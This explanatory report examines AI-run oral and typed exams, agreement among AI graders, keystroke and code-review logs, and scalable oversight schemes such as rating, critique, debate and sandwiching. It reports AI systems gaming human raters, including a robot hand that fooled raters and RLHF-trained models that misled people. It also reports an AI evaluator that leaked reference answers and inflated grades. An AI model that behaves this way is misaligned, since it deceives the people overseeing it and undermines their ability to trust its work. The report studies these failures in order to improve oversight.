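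The agent's interruptions during silences have been harder to fix. It would ask "Are you there?" after five seconds without speech, often while a student was working out an answer. Ipeirotis and Rizakos raised the limit to 15 seconds, but students still complained, and the next version will wait 30. The interruptions are especially unfair to students who stammer or are thinking in a second language.

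The agent also spoke in a voice cloned from a professor's conference speech. Students called it condescending and said it shouted at them. The student newspaper, WSN (2026), reported that the voice's "intensity" made some of them more anxious. Switching to a calmer stock voice ended the complaints.

Fewer students found the exam stressful after these repairs, but the spring students were different people and several things had changed at once. When the survey asked students to compare the exam with a written one, half of the fall group thought it measured their understanding worse and only a fifth thought it was better. In spring the figures were 41% and 22%. Students were therefore less convinced by the exam than another of the survey's main results suggests, in which about two-thirds or more in each term agreed that it tested their actual understanding.

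### A typed exam with a hidden evaluator

*Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) describes a chat-based exam at the University of Illinois that uses two AI agents. One, the interviewer, chats with the student. The other, a hidden evaluator, holds the rubric and reference answers, tracks what the student has shown, and tells the interviewer what to do next, such as ask for more detail. The interviewer never receives the reference answers, so students should not be able to trick it into revealing them.

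The evaluator gives less credit for answers that needed more help. For example, if the topic is the Turing test, a student who volunteers that it involves an interrogator, a human and a machine gets full credit on that point, while one who says so only after the interviewer asks "who participates in the test?" gets partial credit.

Challen and Zilles first tested the system on 11 simulated students, each played by an AI model. Five were honest, with differing levels of knowledge or willingness to volunteer it. The other six knew nothing but tried to get a good grade anyway, for example by confidently making things up. At first, a model playing an ignorant student would reveal real knowledge of the Turing test, so Challen and Zilles invented a topic that no model could have learned about in training, an ecology method called the "Korvath Procedure". The system then gave all 11 simulated students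 the correct grades and passed all 619 automated checks. These perfect results are less impressive than they sound, because the researchers had revised the system until it achieved them.

Exams with real students exposed a fault that the checks had missed. The course's eleven students made 41 attempts at exams that did not count towards their grades. After the term, Challen and Zilles had a different model, Claude Fable 5, regrade the transcripts. It gave the same grade as the original evaluator only 35% of the time. The original evaluator had given the top grade to 20 of the 40 attempts it graded, while Fable gave it to 2. Regrading with the original model also produced stricter results, so the choice of model was not the main cause. The original evaluator had built up its grade turn by turn and had given students credit for ideas that the interviewer's questions had prompted.

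Challen and Zilles reproduced the fault with a twelfth simulated student, who knew everything but volunteered nothing. In trying to draw answers from this student, the evaluator leaked terms from the reference answers into its guidance to the interviewer, then gave the student the top grade. None of the first 11 simulated students had behaved this way, so all 619 checks had missed the problem. Challen and Zilles now plan to base the official grade on a second reading of the whole transcript.

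They also each graded ten transcripts without seeing the machine's grades. They agreed exactly on six and differed by two grades on one, partly because they combined the scores for separate questions in different ways. The two AI regraders agreed exactly on seven of the same ten. With so few transcripts and no settled human standard, these comparisons cannot establish which grades were right.

### Questions about a student's own code

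The New York agents saw only a summary of each project. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes a system at Bar-Ilan University that reads the student's program and asks about particular lines. It examined 247 students in an operating systems course over 546 sittings. The AI models cost no more than $1.37 per sitting on average. Students could use AI to write the code. They then had 16 minutes to type answers to three questions in a room that was unattended but recorded.

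These graders work independently. One model scores the quality of the code without seeing the exam. Another scores the exam without direct access to the code, so a polished program does not influence the score for understanding. A fixed formula combines the two scores, with three-quarters of the weight on the exam.

Exam scores barely correlated with code quality (−0.07) but correlated moderately with students' average grades across their degree (0.42). This is roughly the expected pattern if the exam measured understanding and code quality no longer did. But an exam that rewarded clear writing or general diligence might also correlate with degree grades, and Sarne and colleagues have not compared the exam scores with human examiners' scores.

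### Why agreement does not establish validity

Graders can agree because they make the same mistake. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked leading models from three companies which of two AI responses was better. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

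For *n* graders whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent graders that would provide as much information is approximately:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For these three models, this gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent graders of the same ability would almost never agree on a wrong answer. Kohli's models are now dated. Their task was to judge how one sentence relates to another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. Neither experiment used oral exams, so the exact figures may not carry over to them.

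Models that deliberate can also shift toward the majority's answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges either true or false background beliefs, showed them a debate and then let them deliberate. In panels of three copies of one model, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time and judges in the majority only 8%. When the judges had to reach a consensus, these panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Accuracy was low because the researchers had deliberately misled about half of the judges. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, deliberation raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The New York panel also mixes models but has only three members, and Carro and colleagues found no clear benefit at that size.

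Ipeirotis and Rizakos think their models changed scores because of evidence, since the models quoted the transcript and sometimes kept their scores, but they accept that they cannot rule out the other explanation. Either way, the three scores are no longer independent after deliberation. The alpha of 0.52 from before deliberation is therefore a better guide than the later 0.86 to how consistently the models grade on their own.

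*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) found that AI judges changed their rating of an identical answer once they could see what others had said about the question. The judges gave high ratings to 97.5% of correct answers when they had a reference answer, but to only 73% when they did not. A teacher can supply a reference answer for a question about the Turing test, but it is much harder to do so for a question about why a student made a particular choice in her own project.

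Agreement between models can hide a dispute among qualified examiners about standards. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, compared graders on 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. Three leading models agreed with an alpha of 0.77, while three qualified examiners reached only 0.36. The whole gap came from one question, because the official rules do not specify how to mark a correct conclusion that leaves out a crucial section of the law. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, while the third gave them 1 or 2. None of the 26 models in the wider study consistently marked as strictly as the third examiner.

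### The comparison with experts that is missing

The New York exam has had one informal check against human judgement. The instructor and a teaching assistant graded all 36 fall exams, and the instructor's marks were closest to those of the lenient Gemini. After reading the stricter models' evidence, the instructor accepted most of their lower scores. This is weak support for those scores, because the instructor was no longer judging independently after reading detailed arguments for them.

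The scores also seem to have revealed a gap in teaching. Students averaged 1.94 out of 4 on experimentation in fall, and the instructors realised they had spent too little time on it. They gave it more time in spring, and the average rose to 2.70. This is mild evidence that the grades track knowledge, though the students were different and one of the grading models was newer.

A proper test would start with a random sample of exams, including those on which the models agreed. If 5% of the grades were badly wrong, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Several trained examiners from outside the course would grade each recording independently, using criteria set in advance, without seeing the AI's scores or arguments. The researchers would check whether the AI differed from the examiners more than the examiners differed from each other, particularly near the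 pass mark and among students who stammer or speak English as a second language.

Using several experts matters because they may not agree either. In *InterviewPlayground* (2026), three researchers rated excerpts from a mix of human interviews and interviews with AI-simulated participants. Their agreement on how much understanding the participants showed was low (alpha = 0.46). In *Large Language Models as Examinees and Graders* (Huang, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), six AI models and three surgeons graded mock surgical orals, and the surgeons were not told whose answers they were marking. The AI graders were more consistent, while the surgeons tended to rank the candidates in conflicting orders. But all the candidates were AI models, there were only three cases, and the surgeons had not practised applying the rubric together. In *AI-simulated clinical consultations*, where the candidate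 was also an AI system, an AI examiner agreed with clinicians slightly better than they agreed with one another, although it struggled where a case called for stricter marking.

Grading recordings would still not test how well the examiner chooses questions, which is half of the job. An expert who reads a student's vague answer can't know what the student would have said to a better follow-up question. Some students should therefore take two oral exams, one with a human examiner and one with AI, in random order. If the AI passed students whom good human examiners failed, the recordings would help show whether its questions or its grading was at fault.

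### Live help during an unsupervised exam

However accurate the grading, the answers in an unsupervised exam may not be the student's own. Ipeirotis and Rizakos accept that a second AI system could feed answers to a student at home, and that the transcript and video might not reveal it. Follow-up questions expose a memorised script, but they help much less here because the second system can answer them too. The webcam recording does make cheating riskier.

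Typed exams taken at home are at least as exposed to cheating, since a student can pass each question to another chatbot. Challen and Zilles suggest using unsupervised exams for practice and supervised ones for credit. They piloted their end-of-term exam on locked-down computers with a proctor present. Typed exams are well suited to supervision because one proctor can watch a whole room. But students would no longer be able to choose when to take the exam, which was the feature the New York students praised most, and they could still cheat with hidden devices such as smart glasses.

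### When AI certifies the people who oversee it

Suppose the hospital uses an AI oral exam to decide who may approve AI-written analyses. The hospital needs these people because its AI system sometimes makes mistakes, including some that other AI systems also miss. An AI examiner that misses the same mistakes is unlikely to ask about them. It might also mark down a candidate for correctly pointing one out.

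Suppose, for example, that 30 of 100 candidates can recognise a certain flaw. If the examiner never asks about the flaw, and the ability to recognise it is unrelated to the rest of the exam, about 30% of those who pass will be able to recognise it, which is no better than choosing at random. Now suppose the examiner passes 80% of the candidates who can't recognise the flaw, but only 40% of those who can, because they keep raising it. Then 56 of the first group and 12 of the second will pass, and only 18% of the hospital's certified overseers will be able to recognise the flaw, which is worse than choosing at random.

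These numbers are invented, and none of the systems described here has examined overseers, so it is unclear how often this would happen. Current models can recognise most textbook statistical errors and would probably give a candidate credit for pointing them out. The danger is with the errors they don't recognise, which are also the ones the hospital most needs a human to check for.

Using an examiner from another company would offer only limited protection. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company (correlations of 0.42 and 0.40). A panel of models would not necessarily help, because a person who steps in only when the models disagree will miss any mistake they all make. Human examiners have blind spots too, but there is less reason to expect theirs to match those of the system under review.

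AI could still conduct the interviews if human experts controlled the content. The experts would write the reference answers and choose the questions, starting with ones about mistakes that AI systems have missed before. They would also need to grade a random sample of the interviews themselves, including some that every model had given a passing grade.

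## Logs of how work was made or reviewed

A process log records how a person made or reviewed a piece of work, for example through her keystrokes, earlier versions of a document or conversations with an AI system. Ordinary writing and coding software can keep these logs automatically, so a university could have one for every student without needing examiners, as it would for oral exams on finished work. Logs can be good evidence of what a person did, but they are much weaker evidence of what she understood.

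### What each kind of log records

Suppose the statistics student has to hand in a log with her hospital report. It could take several forms:

| Log | What it records | What an examiner can infer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version history | Saved states of a document or program, with times | Whether the work grew gradually or arrived in large blocks | Where a large block came from |
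| Keystroke log | Every key press, mouse action and cursor position, with precise times | Whether she seems to have composed the text or copied it | Whether the ideas were hers |
| Saved AI conversations | Her prompts and the system's answers | What help she asked for | Whether she used other tools, and whether she understood the answers |
| Staged drafts | An outline, a draft and a final version, handed in weeks apart | How her argument changed and whether she acted on comments | Who wrote each stage |

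If a document's version history shows 900 words appearing in a single second, the writer pasted them, but the text may have come from a chatbot or from their own notes. A program's gradual growth is also weak evidence of who wrote it, because a coding agent can save its work in dozens of small steps, as a careful programmer would.

Saved conversations can show what finished work doesn't, such as whether a student asked the AI to explain the code it wrote for her, as some of the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study did. But a student who knows that an examiner will read her conversation can ask thoughtful questions for show and do the rest of the work in another chatbot.

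Staged drafts make students start early and give teachers a chance to comment. But they are weak evidence of authorship, since a model can write an outline, a flawed draft and an improved version as easily as the final report.

### Pauses before difficult passages

Keystroke logs have attracted the most technical work. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (Hao and Fauss, 2024) explains how they can distinguish composing from copying, using a psychological model in which a writer thinks of something to say, puts it into words, types it and judges the result. Someone who copies a finished text can skip the first two steps and has less reason to judge and revise. Composing should therefore produce long pauses, bursts of typing and rewritten phrases, while copying should produce steadier typing.

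Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, puts typical planning pauses at one to five seconds and the gaps between keys within a burst at 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. His main measure, the Cognitive Load Correlation, captures whether the longer pauses come before the more difficult words. The software gives each word a complexity score, such as how hard it is to predict from the words before it, and measures the pause just before the writer typed it. It then ranks the words by complexity and by pause, and calculates how well the two rankings agree. With *n* words and no ties, the correlation is:

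ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between a word's two ranks. A correlation of 1 means that the pauses rise exactly in step with complexity, and 0 means that the two are unrelated. Take five words from the middle of a sentence in the hospital report, "the effect depends on censoring", with invented pauses in milliseconds:

| Word, from easiest to hardest | Pause when composing | Rank | Pause when copying | Rank |
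|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 180 | 2 | 165 | 3 |
| the | 150 | 1 | 140 | 1 |
| effect | 2,400 | 5 | 190 | 5 |
| depends | 900 | 4 | 180 | 4 |
| censoring | 400 | 3 | 150 | 2 |

The squared differences add up to 10 for composing and 18 for copying, which gives correlations of 0.5 and 0.1. The two rankings differ only in the order of "on" and "censoring", so five words are far too few to judge anyone by. A real analysis would use hundreds. Because the measure uses ranks within one session, typing slowly does not in itself lower the score.

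Condrey reports correlations of 0.35 to 0.55 for people composing text and below 0.15 for people copying it. The two ranges come from different people doing different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect the tasks or the typists rather than the difference between composing and copying. One of the composing data sets has only ten writers, and much of the copying data comes from a very large typing study. A better experiment would have the same people both compose and copy, which Condrey names as a priority for future research.

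### How well the logs separate composing from copying

Condrey also trained a classifier on seven typing features, including an approximation of the Cognitive Load Correlation, and reports an AUC of 0.83. This means that the classifier gave a randomly chosen copied essay a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine one 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two features that contributed most were the variation in the gaps between keystrokes and the similarity of each gap to the one before, so the result supports the correlation only indirectly.

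The genuine essays came from the KLiCKe corpus, a public collection that Tian, Crossley and Van Waes (2025) describe in *The KLiCKe Corpus*. In 2022, nearly 5,000 American adults were paid to write argumentative essays online. They also took short typing tests in which they copied phrases, but nobody copied a whole essay. Condrey tested the classifier against four kinds of cheating, from simple pasting to expert forgery, but doesn't explain how he produced the examples. He presumably simulated them. If so, the 0.83 figure depends on how closely the simulations resemble real students' cheating. He works for Writerslogic, an authorship verification company, and would benefit if universities adopted this approach.

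Peer-reviewed research provides stronger support. In the *Journal of Educational Measurement*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied keystroke data from a large-scale writing assessment. According to Hao and Fauss, they identified non-authentic texts with accuracy that could exceed 90%. In an earlier controlled experiment, Zhang, Deane and Hao distinguished copying from composing with over 95% accuracy. These researchers have an interest too, since several work at Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the TOEFL and GRE, but they had access to logs from real tests.

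A timed test is probably an easier setting for keystroke logging than coursework, because everyone writes in one sitting, in the same software, with nothing prepared. The statistics student works on her report for weeks, perhaps on two computers, and may type up paragraphs she first wrote by hand, which would make her log look like a copyist's even though every word was hers. It would be just as easy to miss that she had put a chatbot's argument into her own words, because neither a keystroke log nor an AI-text detector can show that.

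A university might try to reduce errors by comparing each log with the student's earlier ones. *Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features* cites research by Deane and Zhang, which found that only a limited set of keystroke features was even moderately stable between essay questions. A student whose pauses change between two assignments may have found the second topic harder.

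People can also imitate the timing of composition, so an unsuspicious log does not prove that a student composed the text.

### What a flag is worth

An examiner cannot work out from the AUC alone how many accusations will be right, because that also depends on how many students copied and how suspicious an essay must look before the software flags it.

Suppose the suspicion scores for genuine and copied essays follow two normal distributions (bell curves) of the same width. If their averages are *d* standard deviations apart, the AUC equals Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. An AUC of 0.83 means *d* is about 1.35. With the cut-off halfway between the averages, the software catches about 75% of copied essays, which is Φ(0.67), and wrongly flags about 25% of genuine ones.

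Now imagine 1,000 essays, 200 of them copied. The software flags 150 of the copied essays and 200 of the 800 genuine ones, so only 150 of its 350 flags are right. A stricter cut-off makes each flag more trustworthy but misses more copying:

| Genuine essays wrongly flagged | Copied essays caught, out of 200 | Genuine essays flagged, out of 800 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 150 | 200 | 43% |
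| 5% | 77 | 40 | 66% |
| 1% | 33 | 8 | 80% |

Even the strictest of these cut-offs would accuse eight innocent students while missing five-sixths of the copied essays.

Even with an accuracy of 90%, the software's flags would be much less reliable in a course where cheating is rare than in one where it is common. If that accuracy applied equally to copied and genuine essays, the software would flag 180 copied essays and 80 genuine ones, and 69% of its flags would be right. But if only 20 of the 1,000 students had copied, it would flag 18 of them along with 98 innocent students, and only 16% of its flags would be right.

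Flags are more useful for choosing whom to question. If a department had time for 350 short oral exams, picking students at random would reach about 70 of the 200 who copied, while picking the flagged students would reach 150. The exam could then test whether each student understands the report, and the department wouldn't have to punish anyone for a pattern of pauses. It should also question some students whose logs look normal, since the software would miss 50 of those who copied. Hao and Fauss likewise expect such tools to assist human proctors in remote tests rather than replace them.

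### Privacy and disability

A keystroke log can also identify the person who typed it. *Benchmark Keystroke Biometrics Accuracy From High-Stakes Writing Tasks* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2021) used logs from a high-stakes writing test. According to Hao and Fauss, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish 3,110 pairs of essays by the same person from as many pairs by different people. Its equal error rate was 4.7%, meaning that it misclassified 4.7% of each kind of pair when the cut-off was set to make the two error rates equal. The rate for fingerprints is far lower, at around 0.2%, but the rate for Condrey's classifier, under the assumptions used above, is 25%. The comparison with Condrey's classifier is rough because the data sets are different, but if a university collects these logs to find out how students wrote, the logs may be more reliable for identifying the students.

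In a supervised exam this could help to show that the same person sat two tests. In coursework it means the university holds biometric data that could identify students elsewhere. Condrey proposes rounding every interval down to a multiple of five milliseconds. This changes a one-second planning pause by at most 0.5%, but a gap of 100 milliseconds by up to 5%, so it should blur a person's typing style more than her planning. However, he estimated the effect on privacy from other people's published figures rather than measuring it. According to one of those figures, the error rate for identifying typists rises by only 4.2% when the clock is three times as coarse as he proposes, so the rounding may not protect students much.

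He also says the software would record when a student pressed each key but not which key. But his main measure has to match each pause to the word that followed, and he doesn't explain how the software would do this without knowing what the student typed.

Students who submit an essay expect to be judged on what they wrote, not on where they paused while writing it. Condrey therefore wants recording to be opt-in. Students should be able to pause it, delete their data, or choose an alternative such as an oral defence without losing marks. These terms are fair, but a student who plans to copy will decline to be recorded, so the university needs the oral defence anyway. He also recommends deleting the raw timings once the university has reached a decision, which protects privacy but leaves a student who wants to appeal without the evidence.

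Saved AI conversations raise a different problem, because people ask chatbots about their health and families as well as their homework. A university that wants to read these conversations should provide a separate account for coursework.

Keystroke timing also works badly for many disabled people. Someone who dictates produces no keystrokes while composing. Pause length depends partly on the device when someone types with an eye-gaze keyboard or a switch. A blind student may stop typing to listen to a screen reader. Tremor or repetitive strain injury can make typing irregular for reasons unrelated to the text. Condrey accepts that his study does not cover these groups, and suggests measuring each person against their own baseline or offering another method.

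For other groups, the direction of the error is harder to predict. Condrey expects second-language writers to pause while they search for words, which could make their copying look like composing. Tian and colleagues found that better essays went with shorter pauses, proportionally fewer deletions and a steadier writing process, which could lead a classifier to label strong writers' original work as copying. However, Condrey reports that Jiang and colleagues found negligible differences in fairness between demographic groups, apart from small effects for gender. That is encouraging for similar tests, but a university should still check error rates for its own students.

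### Logs of people reviewing code

Organisations also keep logs of how people check work. Software teams have some of the best, because their systems record every step of a review. A programmer usually submits each change as a "pull request", which a colleague can comment on, approve or reject before the team merges it into the program.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) used these records to measure how closely people review changes to public AI software. It covered 224 organisations and compared the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. For changes without detected AI use, human reviewers wrote 3.96 comments per thousand lines of code in early 2024 and 1.82 in June 2026, or 46% of the earlier rate. Changes with detected AI use received 1.44, or 36% of that same early 2024 rate. The share of changes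 without detected AI use that had any human review stayed at about 80%, so a manager who tracked only that share would have missed the decline in comments.

Part of the drop in comments per line comes from changes getting larger. The study's monthly figures imply that the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while the number of comments on it fell from about 1.45 to 1.10. Comments per line therefore fell by about half, but comments per change fell by only about a quarter. Changes made with AI received about as many comments as the others.

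Reviewers may be leaving fewer comments without paying less attention. AI reviewers may have caught the simple faults before a person looked, and cleaner code needs fewer comments. The line counts include automatically generated files, which few people would read anyway. The comparison between AI and non-AI changes is also imprecise, because Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI only from traces such as a tool's signature. They found such traces in 17% of changes by the end and treat this as the minimum share that involved AI.

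He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, had better data on AI use but from only one company. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged changes per engineer with AI, which the firm reached in the tenth month. Total changes grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

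The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%, while silent approvals stayed near 50%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. If the earlier shares held in early 2025, then for every 100 changes at that time the numbers are roughly these:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
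| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 145 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 100 |

People were therefore writing comments on more changes than before, but the number that nobody reviewed had grown about ninefold.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The evidence against slow damage is weaker, because developers have to notice a fault before they reverse the change, and design problems may take years to show. The firm was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so other firms may see smaller changes.

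The same records offer some evidence that people check AI-written code before approving it. After the target was set, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9% more human comments. Practice varies between projects, however. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source software, most changes made by people working with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got such changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did.

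### Why activity is not understanding

None of these records shows what a reviewer understood. An engineer who approves a change without comment may have read every line and found nothing wrong, and a reviewer who comments may only be asking for a clearer variable name. Even the low reversal rate is evidence about the code rather than the reviewers, because a program can work perfectly when nobody at the company could explain it. That lack of understanding may not matter until the program fails or has to be changed.

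Bodkin and colleagues propose five measures of human attention, most of which would rely on saved conversations between staff and AI agents. They have AI research laboratories in mind, but the measures would also fit the hospital where the statistics student now approves AI-written analyses:

| Measure | What it looks for | What it might look for at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | How concrete a person's instructions are, and how she keeps or revises them | She states which patients to include and why |
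| Interaction depth | Whether she probes, questions and redirects the AI system | She asks what happens if the eleven patients stay in |
| Inspection | How often and how long she looks at the output | She opens the data as well as the summary |
| Documentation | How full and accurate the written record is, and how much people revise it | She corrects the account of the method |
| Review | How often and how fast people review the work, and what they comment on | She queries the estimated effect before approving it |

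These measures are better than counting approvals, but nobody has piloted most of them. Bodkin and colleagues say that stable figures are not evidence of good comprehension, and that a change does not prove bad comprehension. They would use the figures to help choose which work to examine in a comprehension audit, an independent oral examination of the people responsible for that work.

They illustrate the problem with an invented case that an AI model drafted and they edited. A team has built a program that tests many versions of an AI model and automatically promotes the one with the best score. Coding agents wrote about 70% of the code. The automated tests passed, a person reviewed every change, and reviews took a normal amount of time. The team leader explains the design well, but when asked about runs that stop early, he says the program leaves them out of the ranking. In fact, the code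 gives them a typical score for every test they didn't finish, so an incomplete run could win. Nobody on the team knows whether one ever has.

The auditors in this story chose the team after its output had tripled and its comments per line had fallen, so Bodkin and colleagues are not quite right to say that every process measure looked healthy. The story illustrates both the use and the limits of logs, because the fall in comments was a good reason to ask questions but could not have shown anyone which part of the program the team had misunderstood.

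The hospital would have the same difficulty. Suppose two overseers each open an analysis, spend twelve minutes on it, look at the data and click "approve". One works out which way the missing patients would bias the result, while the other reads every page, follows most of the words and trusts the conclusion. Their log entries would be identical. Recording more detail, such as mouse movements, would show more precisely where each of them looked, but not what they understood.

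Logs are more useful for ruling out understanding than for confirming it. If an overseer approved a forty-page analysis eight seconds after it arrived, and had no earlier access to it, she can't have checked it. The hospital can act on that without asking her about statistics. But if the log shows twelve minutes, or even two hours, the hospital can't conclude that she did check it.

Setting targets for what the log records would weaken even this evidence. If the hospital required at least ten minutes and one written comment for each approval, overseers with too much to do would leave the page open and write something brief, or have a chatbot write it. The hospital would do better to keep these measures out of performance reviews and use them to decide whom to question.

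Nobody has yet tested whether these measures predict understanding. Bodkin and colleagues suggest comparing them with the results of audits. For a fair comparison, the auditors would have to question both people whose logs look careless and people whose logs look diligent, without knowing which were which. If both groups explained their work equally well, the hospital could stop collecting the logs.

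## What scalable oversight asks the human to understand

An overseer may be unable to follow everything an AI system has done, however long she spends on it. Researchers who work on scalable oversight try to help her make good decisions anyway, by changing what she has to look at and judge. Four schemes have been especially influential:

| Scheme | What the human sees | What she must judge | What goes wrong if she doesn't understand |
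|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Two or more answers to the same request | Which answer is better | The AI system learns to give answers that only look right |
| Critique | An answer and an AI-written list of its faults | Whether each fault is real and whether the list is complete | She accepts invented faults and misses any that the list leaves out |
| Debate | Two AI systems arguing for opposing answers | Which side has the better case | The more persuasive side wins even if it is wrong |
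| Decomposition | One small part of the work at a time | Whether that part is correct | Nobody notices faults in how the parts fit together |

### Rating answers for training

Most chatbots learn partly from people's ratings. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. From many such choices, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts what raters will prefer. If two answers have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is:

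*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. No step checks whether the preferred answer is true, so the chatbot learns to give whatever answers raters like.

Human feedback works well when people can recognise good work that they couldn't produce. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons of short video clips. But when the same research group trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it seemed to the raters to be holding the object.

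Text can mislead raters in a similar way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Training on human feedback didn't make the model better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming. The time limit probably made this worse, though paid raters are often in a hurry too.

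Suppose a rater compares two analyses of the hospital's recovery data. One leaves out the eleven patients and reports a clear benefit, while the other includes them and reports a less certain one. A rater who doesn't know why the eleven matter may well prefer the first, and many such ratings would teach the model to leave out patients who make a result less clear.

### Reviewing with AI-written critiques

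An overseer can use a critique to see where to look. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). The models could sometimes recognise a poor answer without being able to explain what was wrong with it, so a short list of faults did not guarantee that the rest of the answer was sound.

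The critic can also be wrong. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues found that AI critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic did alone, which suggests that the people used some judgement of their own.

At the hospital, a critic might write that leaving out the eleven patients makes the average recovery look too fast. This helps an overseer a lot if she would have missed the problem but can follow the reasoning once she reads it. If she can't follow it, she must either trust the critic or ignore it, so she adds nothing to what the two AI systems could have produced without her.

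AI now routinely reviews code, and it may be replacing human review as well as assisting it. At one firm, studied by He and colleagues, people reviewed a smaller share of code changes as automated review spread.

### Judging a debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. Each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and the hope is that lies are harder to defend than to refute. In their first experiment, the judge was a simple program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, which an honest debater and a dishonest one took turns revealing. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59% to 89%.

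Early results with people were mixed. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people short arguments for opposing answers to hard reading questions, and the arguments did not help them answer correctly. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had stronger models debate over several rounds about stories the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

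Most debate experiments use AI judges because they cost less than human judges. Carro and colleagues report that humans correct their judgements through debate but weaker AI models do not. If that holds generally, experiments with weak AI judges may underestimate how much debate helps people.

### Checking a task in parts

Decomposition breaks work that is too big to check into pieces small enough to check. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had a model summarise short passages of a novel, then summarise those summaries, until it had summarised the whole book. Raters could judge each step without having read the novel. The final summaries matched human quality for only about 5% of books, and some read more like a list of events than an account of the story. A rater who sees one passage still can't tell whether it matters to the ending,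 even though language models have improved greatly since then.

Small errors also add up. If an analysis has 20 parts and each has a 98% chance of being correct after checking, the whole analysis has only about a 67% chance of being free of errors (0.98²⁰), assuming that errors in different parts are independent.

Some errors can't be found by checking each part separately. Suppose one part of the hospital analysis removes patients who have no recovery time and includes a note saying so. A second part correctly averages the remaining times, and a third describes the result as the average for all patients admitted. Three people could each check one part and approve it in good faith. To notice the mistake, someone reading the third part has to know what the first part did.

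### Sandwiching

Researchers can test any of these schemes with an experiment called sandwiching, which Cotra described in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). They choose tasks on which a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts then try to get expert-quality results with the model's help, without consulting the experts, and the researchers compare their results with the experts' results.

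Suppose managers at the hospital, who have no statistical training, answer 100 questions about AI-written analyses, with these invented scores:

| Who answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Managers alone | 45 |
| AI system alone | 70 |
| Managers with the AI system | 80 |
| Statisticians | 90 |

The managers' unaided competence is 45 and their assisted performance is 80. An ordinary assessment of finished work would measure only the 80. The experiment also shows that the managers contribute something, because with the AI system they score higher than the system's 70 alone and close half of the gap between the system and the statisticians. If the assisted score had been 70, the managers could have done equally well by copying the system's answers.

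In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early version with exam and reading questions. People who could chat with an unreliable model did better than both the model alone and their own unaided attempts. This is promising for assisted performance, but showing that people came to understand the subjects would take another unaided test afterwards, like those in the tutoring trials.

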